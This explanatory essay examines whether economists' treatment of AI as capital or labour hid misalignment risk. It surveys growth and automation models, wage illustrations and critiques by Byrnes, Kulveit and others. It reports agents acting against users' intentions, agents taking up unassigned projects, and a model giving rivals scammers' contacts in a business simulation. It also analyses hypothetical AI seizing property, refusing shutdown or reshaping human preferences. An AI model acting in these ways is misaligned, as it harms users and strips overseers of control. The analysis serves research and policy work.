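# Whether treating AI as a factor of production hid misalignment risk from economists

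## How economists put AI into a model

Economists study artificial intelligence (AI) mostly as an input to production. They typically model it as a machine, or a stand-in for human workers, that people own and that has no aims of its own. They use these models to answer questions about growth, wages and the division of income between workers and owners. Critics say this habit kept economists from seeing that AI systems might pursue goals their owners did not intend. The dispute matters because governments ask economists for advice on how to tax, regulate and prepare for AI, and economists cannot use a model to study an outcome that its assumptions rule out.

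Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its owners, or people in general, want. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that shape important outcomes. Either can occur without the other. For example, if the owners of a misaligned system notice the gap and can retrain the system or switch it off, they remain in control, though fixing the fault may be expensive.

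Both terms apply most naturally to AI agents, AI systems that choose actions to pursue an objective with little direct oversight. Such agents already depart from their instructions at times. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent evaluator METR, lists 44 cases of agents taking steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers agents under test that jointly took up a project nobody had assigned. The developer Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had acted recklessly in tests, though in pursuit of their assigned tasks.

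### Inputs, owners and income

A production function is a formula that gives output for each combination of inputs. The standard version is Y = A F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Labour is human work, supplied by people who have preferences, decide whether to take a job and spend what they earn. Capital consists of produced inputs such as machines and software. Its owner decides how much to build, rents it out or puts it to use, and collects the proceeds.

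In a competitive market, firms pay each input its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit brings. If doubling every input doubles output, these payments equal total output. So Y = wL + rK, where w is the wage and r is the return on a unit of capital. Every unit of output is therefore some person's income. The labour share is the fraction of total income paid to human workers, wL/Y.

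Economists often use the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = A K^α L^(1−α), because it makes the shares of income easy to see. Capital receives the fraction α and labour receives 1 − α, whatever the quantities of each. A common choice for α is one third, which leaves two thirds for labour.

### AI as capital that takes over tasks

Economists most often model AI by dividing production into many tasks, which machines take over a few at a time. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, present AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than 200 years old, after the steam engine, electricity and semiconductors. In their view, one advantage of this approach is that economists can use the historical record of growth and automation to constrain the model.

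Their simplest version follows a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Output combines many tasks, each with a fixed weight, and the weights sum to one. A worker performs each task until someone automates it, after which one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labour. Adding up all the tasks gives the Cobb–Douglas function again, with α now standing for the combined weight of the automated tasks. The model represents AI as a rise in α. Since α is also capital's share of income, each percentage point added to α moves one percentage point of total income from workers to owners of capital. Automation also raises the long-run growth rate of output per worker, which is g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology. With g at 1% a year, a rise in α from one third to one half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%.

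This version doesn't explain why the capital share and the growth rate in the United States stayed roughly stable while automation continued throughout the twentieth century. Economists have revised it in more than one way. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. Automation displaces workers from old tasks, new tasks reinstate them elsewhere, and the labour share depends on the balance between the two. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

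Aghion and colleagues take another route, through what economists call Baumol's cost disease: sectors where productivity rises slowly take up a growing share of spending. Suppose that tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so that the weakest link limits output. Write β for the fraction of tasks that machines perform, and ρ for a negative number that measures how poorly tasks substitute. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share is then

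(β / (1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K / L)^ρ.

More automation raises the first term. More capital per worker lowers the second, because automated goods become cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to offset the lower price. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so automation approaches 100%, yet workers still collect about two thirds of all income. This result depends heavily on the assumption about substitution, and can disappear if substitution is easier. It can also fail if machines take over the remaining tasks too quickly relative to the rate of investment, in which case capital's share can approach 100%.

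The same chapter considers what happens once machines perform every task in research. New ideas can then speed up the discovery of more ideas, and under some parameter values output becomes infinite in finite time. Aghion and colleagues also model a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human thought. They represent its ability by a single productivity term, which rises faster the higher it is. They then list obstacles that might limit growth: tasks that resist automation, ideas that become harder to find, physical limits such as the laws of thermodynamics, and weaker incentives to innovate when each invention quickly displaces the last. The list does not include an AI system that works towards something its owners did not want.

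This is a little surprising, since the chapter opens with two AI researchers' definition of AI as an agent's ability to achieve goals, though the goals do not reappear in the equations. The phrase "loss of control" does occur in a discussion of how firms are organised, but it refers to a manager delegating decisions to human subordinates. Aghion and colleagues expect AI to reduce this loss by making subordinates easier to monitor and their mistakes easier to reverse.

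In the data, they examine the capital share, which had risen in many American industries since about 2000. Yet they found little correlation between an industry's adoption of robots and the change in its capital share from 2004 to 2014. They caution that market power, unions and the growth of very large firms also affect the shares. They set out to study how automation affects growth and the division of income, and they treat that question carefully.

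### AI as machine labour

Other economists put AI on the labour side of the formula. They usually mean transformative AI, which could do most or all economically valuable work and is roughly what some authors call "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, arrives at this treatment through a short history of scarcity. Before the Industrial Revolution, output came from land and labour. Land was scarce, population grew until food ran short, and wages stayed near subsistence. In the industrial economy, output comes from capital and labour. Firms can build more capital but not more workers, so labour became the bottleneck and wages rose with output.

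For an economy with AGI and capable robots, Korinek writes

Y = A F(K, L + M),

where M stands for machines that do the work of people. The plus sign carries the main assumption. A unit of M does exactly what a unit of L does, so an employer will pay no more for one than for the other. Factories and data centres can multiply M quickly, labour stops being scarce, and Korinek expects wages to fall as the machines accumulate.

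Task-based models reach the same result once machines can perform every task. Korinek summarises scenarios that he developed with the economist Donghyun Suh, in which AI learns to perform tasks in order of complexity. In the baseline AGI scenario, AI can perform all of them within 20 years. Wages grow at first but collapse before full automation, and economic growth settles at 18% a year. If AI can never perform some tasks and automation advances slowly enough, output grows at about 2% a year and wages keep rising.

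If wages collapse, Korinek proposes transferring a small part of the fast-growing output to the workers who lose out. He expects political difficulties among people over this. He lists alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave according to human values and intentions, as one reason some human work may survive AGI, because people may have to remain the judges of what counts as aligned behaviour.

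An illustration with invented numbers shows what the machine-labour treatment implies for income. Let

Y = K^(1/3) (L + M)^(2/3),

with 100 units of capital, 100 units of human labour, and machine labour that rises from 0 to 900. All labour together, human and machine, receives two thirds of income. People supply L/(L + M) of that labour, so the human labour share is (2/3) × L/(L + M). With no machines it is 67%. With 900 units of machine labour, people supply a tenth of all labour and their share is about 7%.

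| Machine labour (M) | Output | Human wages | Rental of machine labour | Return on capital | Human labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67 | 0 | 33 | 67% |
| 100 | 159 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 33% |
| 300 | 252 | 42 | 126 | 84 | 17% |
| 900 | 464 | 31 | 278 | 155 | 7% |

In the illustration, total wages fall by more than half, from 67 to 31, partly because capital stays fixed at 100 while the combined amount of human and AI labour grows tenfold. If capital also grew tenfold, the wage would return to its starting level. The human labour share would still be 7%, because it does not depend on the amount of capital.

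Owners receive all the income that workers do not. In the last row, 278 units go to the owners of the machine labour and 155 to the owners of the other capital. Total human income has risen from 100 to 464, but whether a typical person gains depends on who owns the machines. If everyone owns an equal share, everyone's income more than quadruples, but if a few people own them all, most people must live on a wage less than half of what it was. An economist who works through this model will naturally ask about distribution, because it is the only thing in the model that can go badly wrong.

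### Where a goal could enter

These treatments are still the usual ones, but economists now use others too. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, counts AI agents and catastrophic risk among the subjects that economists of AI now study, and cites recent work on AI systems as tools, delegates or strategic actors. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a handbook on the economics of transformative AI, wrote that economists had so far largely treated AI as a tool for production. The older and newer models can be compared by whether they give AI aims at any of three points: what the AI chooses, what it owns or consumes, and whether it respects property.

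In the illustration, the 900 units of machine labour make no choices. Owners supply them, firms rent them, and each unit delivers its full output wherever a firm puts it to work. M is a quantity, like tonnes of steel. To add the AI's choices to the model, an economist would write down an objective for the AI system and let the system choose actions to pursue it. If that objective matched the owner's exactly, little would change. Hadfield and Koh doubt that it will, because developers cannot specify in advance everything they want and current training methods leave the systems' goals opaque. An agent may therefore be good at pursuing an objective that nobody can state with confidence. Hadfield and Koh discuss AI agents that shop, set prices and bargain for people. A shopping agent that misreads its owner's wishes is misaligned even if it owns nothing.

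The illustration includes no income kept by AI systems. Human owners receive the full rental of 278, and the machines consume nothing for purposes of their own. Aghion and colleagues likewise divide all output between consumption and investment, with no separate claim for AI. An economist could add one by letting AI systems hold wealth or spend resources on ends that don't benefit people. This alone would not have to leave people poorer. If the machines in the last row kept their entire rental, people would still have wages of 31 and a return on capital of 155, for a total of 186, compared with 100 before the machines arrived.

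That 186 is safe only if the AI systems let people keep what they own. The models above assume this without stating it in their equations. Marginal products determine who receives what because the models assume that owners can withhold their property from anyone who does not pay, and can withdraw a machine that does not serve them. An economist would model loss of control at this entry point by letting an AI system take resources without paying, or refuse to be switched off, whenever that served its objective and people could not prevent it. Loss of control cannot occur in the illustration, because the machines do not choose, hold or seize anything, and human income is 464 however capable they become.

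## The case that the words "capital" and "labour" hid the risk

Critics argue that the words "capital" and "labour" carry assumptions that economists stopped noticing long ago, because they held for every earlier machine and worker. Workers learn, make plans and find new things to do, and nobody owns them. Machines do what their owners built them for, and factories make as many as customers will pay for. An AI system that could start a company and also copy itself would fit neither description. An economist who counts it as capital because it is not a person will ask who owns it, what it earns and whose job it takes, but is less likely to ask what it is trying to achieve, because earlier machines had no aims of their own. Leaving AI's aims out of a production function does not by itself prove that economists made a mistake, since every model leaves something out.

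### What the two words carry with them

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the charge bluntly in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025). His first point is that the two categories mix up a superficial difference, whether something is a flesh-and-blood human, with unspoken assumptions that AGI would break. By AGI he means chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that together can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. In his account, people who have seen films about robots already ask good questions about such systems, including what motives the machines will have, who will hold hard power, and whether machines that cooperate while weak might turn on people once strong. They stop asking these questions when an economics course teaches them that AGI is capital, rather like an injection-moulding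 machine.

Alignment researcher Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026) explains why the categories of capital and labour worked for so long. A tractor makes a farmer more productive but takes few decisions and, unlike the farmer, can't learn a new task. The number of people also changes slowly. The distinction was less clear in slave economies, where an economist could count an enslaved person as labour or as capital. Kulveit expects AI to blur it again, because AI systems may multiply like capital, act and learn like workers, and belong either to people or to themselves.

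Some economists make a version of the charge. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) object that most economic models treat AI as a substitute for labour or a complement to human judgment, and so assume that cheap machine output turns directly into value, as every unit of machine labour does in the earlier illustration. They instead model autonomous agents whose work people have to check. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time. Firms then find it profitable to deploy agents whose work they cannot afford to verify, and the agents use up real resources on output that scores well on measurable targets but misses what people wanted. This complaint is more precise than Byrnes's, because Catalini and colleagues pick out one assumption and replace it. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial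 intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also call for new economic theories for AGI, but they blame an economy organised around growth, not the classification of inputs.

Byrnes has only thin evidence that economics training causes the blind spot. He relies on conversations with economists, some of them prominent professors and specialists in automation, and on what they write about future AI. Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, supported him, replying that fellow economists typically assume, without stating it, that AI will always remain a tool in people's hands. Another reader, jmh, thought the fault lay with some economists rather than with economics, which already has the category of human capital, the skills that make a worker productive. jmh also pointed out that Byrnes had not shown that studying economics produced the fault.

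Byrnes apologised for the sarcasm and thought "worse" would have been a better word than "dumber". He agreed that many computer scientists, neuroscientists and even AI developers are also deeply mistaken about AGI, and that economists deserve no more blame than those groups. He also conceded that he might have misjudged the economists' perspective. He still made the narrower claim that economics training contributes to the problem for some economists, who know that nothing like AGI has happened in a real economy and take this as proof that it cannot.

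In August 2025 Byrnes laughed at the idea of an AI model founding a company and running it for years, a remark that has dated. METR reported in November 2026 that public models can complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Early in 2026 Andon Labs had models compete at running simulated vending businesses. When rivals asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for good suppliers, it gave them the contact details of scammers. Byrnes's test takes years, so it would still be under way even if someone had started it on the day he wrote.

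Byrnes also complained that the economist Daron Acemoglu had assumed, without discussion, that no technique far beyond today's language models would arrive within ten years. Acemoglu has since been more explicit about what his forecasts depend on. Fortune (2026) quoted him in June as saying that really large productivity gains from automation would require something close to AGI.

### Prices, growth and GDP

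Byrnes's second point does concern the categories of capital and labour, but it is about prices, not motives. His earlier essay, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, derives it from two beliefs that economists have good reason to hold. The first is that when a population grows, wages may dip, but people find new productive things to do and the demand for labour catches up. The second is that when demand for a manufactured good grows, its price may jump, but manufacturers expand and learn to make it more cheaply, and the price comes back down. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured good. The first belief implies that the chips, electricity and robots that make it up should stay expensive, since each extra AI worker finds something valuable to do, whereas the second implies that they should become cheap.

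Byrnes thinks neither tendency prevails permanently. When the price is high, manufacturers rush to build more, and when it is low, AI entrepreneurs rush to find new uses. He expects supply and demand to keep increasing each other, and the world economy to grow by far more than 100% a year.

Readers objected to Byrnes's conclusion that AGI has no equilibrium price, because a market is in equilibrium whenever supply meets demand at the current price, and that can be true every day of a boom. Byrnes answered that he meant a process that comes to rest. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, the price would jump, manufacturers would build factories, and the price would return to roughly where it started. He sees no such resting point for AGI until solar cells and factories cover the Earth. Another reader noted that "high" and "low" must be measured relative to something. A chip's price could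 rise towards the full value of what the chip can earn and still fall as a fraction of the whole economy, in which case the two beliefs do not conflict.

The argument explicitly assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover. It is a claim about growth, and economists had already reached a similar conclusion using ordinary inputs when Aghion and colleagues derived output that becomes infinite in finite time. Treating AI as a factor of production did not hide the possibility of explosive growth from them.

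Motives affect the demand side of an economy. One reader asked how the argument could work when people consume things for their own sake and machines do not. Byrnes gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who dreamed of rockets as a child, founded Amazon and now spends about $2 billion a year on the rocket company Blue Origin. An economy can run on spending for projects like this as well as on spending for films, and AI systems could have projects too. They might work on cures for cancer if programmers succeeded in giving them that aim, or on galaxy-scale paperclip factories if programmers failed.

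Kulveit raises the same issue about economic models in general. Economists trace all value back to human consumers, so even profit matters only because it reaches human owners and workers. If AI systems owned capital and had their own preferences, their spending should probably count as consumption. An economist could use this second entry point whether they called the AI capital or labour.

Byrnes's third point is that gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor proxy for change. A cheap technology can transform the world while barely affecting GDP, especially if regulation keeps other sectors expensive. A reader answered that if AGI transformed many industries, real GDP would reflect it. The economist Phil Trammell, in an interview with the research institute Epoch AI, went further than Byrnes and said that real GDP "is not a quantity". He added that new goods can reverse the effect of growing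 wealth on people's willingness to give up consumption for safety. These measurement problems would arise with any sufficiently new technology.

Economists also can't learn much from GDP about who is in control, as one of Byrnes's examples shows. National accountants would presumably treat the food of enslaved farm workers as an input to the harvest, like fuel for a tractor. If the law reclassified the workers and nothing else changed, the same food would count as final consumption and measured GDP would jump. Conversely, in the earlier illustration, output would be the same if the machines kept their own rental.

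### Trade, force and copies

Byrnes's fourth point is the most closely related to misalignment and depends the least on the words "capital" and "labour". Introductory economics courses prove that two self-interested parties do better by trading than by keeping apart, but they usually leave out the option of killing the other party and taking what it has.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system would have 100 on its own and 103 if it traded with people, who own property worth 40. The textbook comparison is between 103 and 100, so trade looks better. But if the AI lost 10 in seizing the property, it would end up with 130, more than it would get from trade. If it lost 50, it would end up with 90, and trade would be better. The outcome depends on the balance of power and on what the AI is trying to do, and the theorem about gains from trade covers neither. Economists have begun to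 model this choice formally.

Kulveit identifies the same gap by looking at property rights, which most models take as given. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company maintains. It holds only while the state can detect violations and has the force and the will to act on them. Totalitarian and colonial governments have shown that private property depends on power even when everyone involved is human. Both critics describe the third entry point, whether AI respects property. Economists could miss it just as easily if they classed AI as labour, because their standard models also assume that workers do not seize the factory.

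Trade theory also offers a more comforting argument. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay on work after AGI, bases it on general equilibrium models, in which all prices adjust together until every market clears. In these models, machines need not do every task, even if they are better at all of them. The usual reason is comparative advantage. A producer that is better at everything still gains by leaving some work to others, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

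For example, suppose an AI system can draft ten contracts an hour, worth $10 each, or check 100 invoices an hour. A person can check 50 invoices an hour. Every hour the AI spends on invoices costs its owner $100 in contracts, which is $1 per invoice. The owner would therefore pay a person up to $50 an hour to check them.

Kulveit points out that this reasoning assumes the owner cannot start another copy of the AI. With a second copy, the owner can have invoices checked without giving up contracts, for only the cost of running the copy. Byrnes guesses that a superhuman AI would probably need well under $0.10 of computing power and electricity an hour. At $0.10, the copy checks 100 invoices for ten cents, so a person who checks 50 an hour can charge at most five cents. Comparative advantage still holds, since the owner would hire the person at some wage, but nobody could live on it. Kulveit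 thinks the theory is consistent with wages 10,000 times below the legal minimum, if AGI replaces workers as efficiently as current AI replaces writers of dull advertising text. Small frictions, such as the trouble of working with someone much slower, could then make people not worth hiring at any wage. He compares people in that position to five-year-olds, whom a modern employer can hardly use.

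The argument depends on the second copy staying cheap, and it may not. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the worker, which is what that computing power could earn in its best other use. If the other uses are very valuable, people can still earn a good wage, but labour's share of income goes to zero as computing power expands.

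Restrepo derives this result for AI that has no aims. So the copying argument corrects a mistake about wages, and economists can make the correction within the factor framework. The argument bears on misalignment indirectly, by affecting the AI's choice between trade and force. As human work loses value, the AI's gain of 3 from trading with people shrinks, while the 40 it could take from them does not.

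### Ten assumptions at once

Kulveit also has a broader complaint about how economists build models. They reduce the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and the hard part is deciding what to keep. He thinks they usually get the mathematics right but go wrong in assumptions so basic that most papers never state them.

Economists generally treat human preferences as fairly stable and self-interested. Kulveit compares people living alongside much more capable AI to a five-year-old living with her parents. The parents can change what the child wants, sometimes by manipulation but often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. People might likewise keep all their property and get everything they ask for, yet lose control because AI systems had shaped what they ask for. A model that takes preferences as fixed cannot represent that loss. Kulveit suggests that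 the law might have to protect adults from some kinds of influence, much as it now protects children. He also doubts that economists can keep assuming a definite number of competitors in a market, since nobody knows how to count AI systems that their operators can copy, split and merge.

He then estimates that an analysis depending on ten such assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, holds in 0.6% of cases. That figure comes from multiplying the probabilities (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006), which is valid only if the assumptions are independent, so that learning that some are true does not change the odds on the rest. Without knowing how they are related, one can only place the chance of all ten holding between 0 and 60%.

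These assumptions are probably related. If AI systems remain obedient tools, they will not own capital, seize property or try to change what people want for reasons of their own. Suppose there is an even chance that AI remains a tool. If it does, each assumption holds with probability 90%, and if it does not, each holds with probability 30%. Every assumption is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now

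½ × 0.9^10 + ½ × 0.3^10 ≈ 17%,

which is nearly thirty times Kulveit's figure. The relation can also run the other way. Kulveit notes that some economists combine assumptions that clash, such as AI that owners can copy at will and human wages that hold up only because AI's time is scarce. In that case the true figure could be lower than 0.6%. Still, a 17% chance would be a poor basis for policy, and Ruan, who reviewed the growth models, likewise calls post-AGI output paths "radically assumption-sensitive".

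Kulveit's calculation also depends on one failed assumption being enough to overturn the result. One reader doubted this, because predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share seem to hold even if AIs become consumers. This is a good objection for those two predictions, but it does not apply to conclusions about whether people end up better off.

Kulveit gave two examples of the problem, Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He roughly estimated that the central assumptions have about a one in a thousand chance of holding in the first and one in a hundred in the second. He named Korinek as the leading example of an economist who avoids the mistake. But Korinek's equation for an AGI economy includes no goals for the machines, so Kulveit cannot be objecting simply to leaving goals out of an equation. He accepts narrow models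 when economists clearly state where they stop applying, but objects when people repeat the results as forecasts.

### A different division of inputs

If the old categories mislead economists, better ones might help. Growiec (2019), in *The Hardware-Software Model*, had proposed a replacement six years before Byrnes wrote. He divided inputs by what they do and not by whether they are human. Hardware performs physical actions, and software supplies the instructions. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, write the production function as

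Y = F(L + K, H + Ψ),

where L now stands for physical labour only, and the four inputs are as follows.

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: physical action | Physical labour (L) | Physical capital, including computers (K) |
| Software: instructions | Cognitive work (H) | Digital software, including AI (Ψ) |

The plus signs mean that people and machines can replace each other within a row, but neither row can replace the other, because production needs both action and instructions. The usual production function of capital and labour is the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. Growiec and colleagues argue that this case no longer fits the data. They estimate that digital software contributed 0.75 percentage points of the 2.7% average annual growth in the United States from 1968 to 2019, slightly more than physical capital did.

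The new division makes it easier to see that AI competes with human thinking. Once AI can perform every essential task, human cognitive work is no longer the bottleneck. Growiec and colleagues expect that economic growth would then rise towards the growth rate of computing power, historically 20–30% a year, and that labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

The new division does not give AI a goal. Growiec and colleagues start from the premise that all output comes from "purposefully initiated physical action", which might lead a reader to ask whose purpose it is, but their equation treats digital software as a quantity, the product of technological knowledge, algorithmic skill and computing power. All three entry points therefore remain empty. They acknowledge this, and call the framework too simplified to inform questions about alignment or about existential risk, the chance of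 human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a short summary from March 2025, Growiec adds that his predictions about human work and the labour share hold only if misaligned AI does not cause such a catastrophe first.

Growiec's history suggests that the categories were not decisive. He had redrawn them by 2019, but in the 2025 summary he partly credits posts on LessWrong, the online forum where Byrnes's essay also appeared, with persuading him that AI-driven growth would most likely not benefit humanity. He was then turning to existential risk as a subject.

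To study misalignment, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, keep the hardware–software function but need a separate equation for what the AI maximises. An aligned AI maximises the well-being that people get from their consumption, C, while a misaligned AI replaces C with some other quantity, C*, which may have nothing to do with what people want. The labels "capital" and "labour" may have made the missing objective harder to notice, but they did not prevent economists from adding one. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), for example, keeps AI services as an input alongside labour but lets an agent with its own objective decide how much AI capacity goes into useful work.

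## The case that the simplification was sound and the neglect had other causes

Economists can give AI a goal and keep their production functions, as Growiec and Prettner did, so leaving the goal out is a choice. That choice may be reasonable, because someone studying who will own the machines can set misalignment aside and take one problem at a time. Economists may have built sound models and still paid misalignment too little attention, for reasons unrelated to the words "capital" and "labour".

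### Assuming that AI stays aligned

Suppose an economist assumes that AI systems do what their owners want and that courts protect property, and concludes that wealth will concentrate. That conclusion is conditional on both assumptions, so the possibility of misaligned AI limits when it applies without refuting it. The conclusion is still worth knowing, because it means that people who solved the alignment problem would then face a problem of distribution.

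This defence works only if economists state the conditions their models depend on and readers remember them. Kulveit accepts narrow models on those terms but thinks that Acemoglu's paper and Trammell's essay do not meet them.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements across an economy. The total gain is roughly the fraction of tasks AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected 5% of tasks and made them 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 0.65%. Acemoglu estimates a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years.

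He states that the rule holds as long as AI works by making tasks cheaper or workers more productive at them. He also allows for some harm, since new tasks such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online may have negative social value. In that example, people choose the harmful aim and the AI carries it out.

Acemoglu's ceiling on the gains from AI would probably hold even if AI systems had minor aims of their own. Firms would have to spend more on checking the work, which would reduce their savings and make the gains smaller. His estimate may well be too low, but the reason would be progress in what AI can do, not misalignment. He judged that most of the affected tasks were either of low value or not yet possible to automate reliably, whereas AI agents now often finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more.

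In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider a much larger change. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds little. As the rich accumulate capital, the return on each unit falls and wages rise, which keeps inequality in check.

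Once robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful and this check disappears. Capital's share of income approaches 100%, and the people who save most grow richer relative to everyone else. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. It is now 0.42 in the United States before redistribution, and the highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that it might settle at around 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same rate of tax. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

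They acknowledge that much of this is conditional. They make no claim about when AGI will arrive, and say they want to explore what follows if Piketty's model holds in an economy driven by capital. Eleven days after publishing the essay, they added a definition of "full automation" as a state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. They never say they are assuming aligned AI, but they treat future AI entrepreneurs as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

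Trammell and Patel do question whether the law will hold. A ruling elite with a robotic army could put down a revolt without popular support, and they warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default. They suggest that people who are no longer needed for production might keep some political power because they can still cause destruction. In each of these cases the machines obey somebody, so Trammell and Patel examine the third entry point, respect for property, only by asking whether people will respect it.

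Patel's own summary of the essay also leaves out the unstated condition. He writes that full automation will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies. Kulveit's complaint is that narrow analysis like this reaches readers as a forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded within days, in *Dos Capital*, that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated and may not realise they are making them. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht set out to address the essay's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Both claims are worth examining, but an economist can examine them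 without considering the AIs' goals.

### Whether one disclaimer is enough

Readers of Kulveit's essay argued over how much Trammell should have disclosed. Kulveit had endorsed six points from Claude Opus 4.6's critique of the Trammell essay. The reader who had earlier defended predictions about growth and the labour share thought the six points came down to two: AI might be misaligned and have aims of its own, and law, democracy or markets might break down. This reader agreed that Trammell should have said he was assuming a very good solution to alignment and the survival of current institutions, but thought a list of ten assumptions was unnecessary.

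Kulveit disagreed, because in a debate about distribution it matters whom the AI is aligned to. He imagined a wealthy philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and has AI systems run it, because people would be less reliable at keeping to its mission. The foundation keeps the intellectual property it creates and reinvests the income. The founder can no longer alter it, even if he changes his mind. The AI systems have all followed their instructions and the law, yet no person receives or controls the income.

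Trammell and Patel's own reasoning implies that such a foundation could become important. They expect wealth to flow to whoever saves most and commits most firmly to saving, and they note that AI agents may be able to commit more easily than people. Suppose the foundation starts with 1% of all capital, capital earns 20% a year, and people spend half of their returns while the foundation reinvests everything. The foundation's wealth then grows by 20% a year and everyone else's by 10%. It would own half of all capital after about 53 years and 98% after a century. American law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel expect returns so high that this minimum would hardly matter.

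If "aligned" means that all AI systems together serve the good of humanity, one disclaimer covers the assumptions the argument rests on. But Kulveit points out that the inequality Trammell and Patel worry about would then probably disappear too. If "aligned" means only that each system follows its instructions, people may still end up owning almost nothing even though the disclaimer is true. A useful disclaimer therefore has to specify whom AI systems obey and whether anything other than a person can accumulate wealth. That would take two or three sentences, closer to what the reader asked for than to Kulveit's ten assumptions.

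The table gives the main conclusions of the two texts and what would probably happen to each conclusion if AI systems had goals. The first conclusion is Acemoglu's and the others are Trammell and Patel's.

| Conclusion | AI systems have goals but obey the law | AI systems can also take property |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds at most 0.66% to productivity in ten years | Holds as a ceiling if AI does no more than he assumed | Tells us little about what people will have |
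| Labour's share of income falls towards zero | Holds | Holds as long as anyone pays wages |
| The heirs of today's richest savers own nearly everything | Fails if AI systems control capital and save more than people do | Fails |
| A progressive tax on capital can limit inequality | Holds if the tax reaches capital that no person controls | Fails unless people can still collect the tax |

One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay thought its conclusion about heirs would fail even without theft. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know better than people which kinds were worth buying, so the human share would drift towards zero. The same reader doubted that a capacity for destruction would protect democracy. Biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and a government that feared such weapons would have reason to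 want fewer people at large.

### Disbelief in very capable AI

The word "hid" implies that economists would have paid more attention to misalignment if they had not thought of AI as a factor of production. Nobody can run that experiment, but we would expect different evidence under each rival explanation. If economists ignored misalignment because they did not expect very capable AI, the ones who do expect it should be studying misalignment. If they lacked formal models to work with, their interest should have grown once such models appeared. If journals turned the work away, there should be plenty of it in essays and working papers.

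*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence on what economists expect from AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. Respondents forecast growth, productivity, employment and the concentration of wealth in the United States for 2030 and 2050. They first gave overall forecasts, then estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and made forecasts for each.

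In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and could run a company as well as a competent chief executive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, reports that economists put 14% on rapid progress and 47% on moderate. Their total of 61% was close to the AI experts' 62% and a little above the public's 59% and the superforecasters' 55%. On this evidence, economists were no more sceptical about AI's capabilities than the people who build it or write policy for it.

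They did expect those capabilities to change the economy less than Byrnes does. The median economist forecast annual growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly. In that rapid scenario, they also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050, and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%. Each of these figures has a precedent in American history. Byrnes expects AGI to produce growth far above 100% a year, although the AGI he has in mind is more capable than the AI in the rapid scenario.

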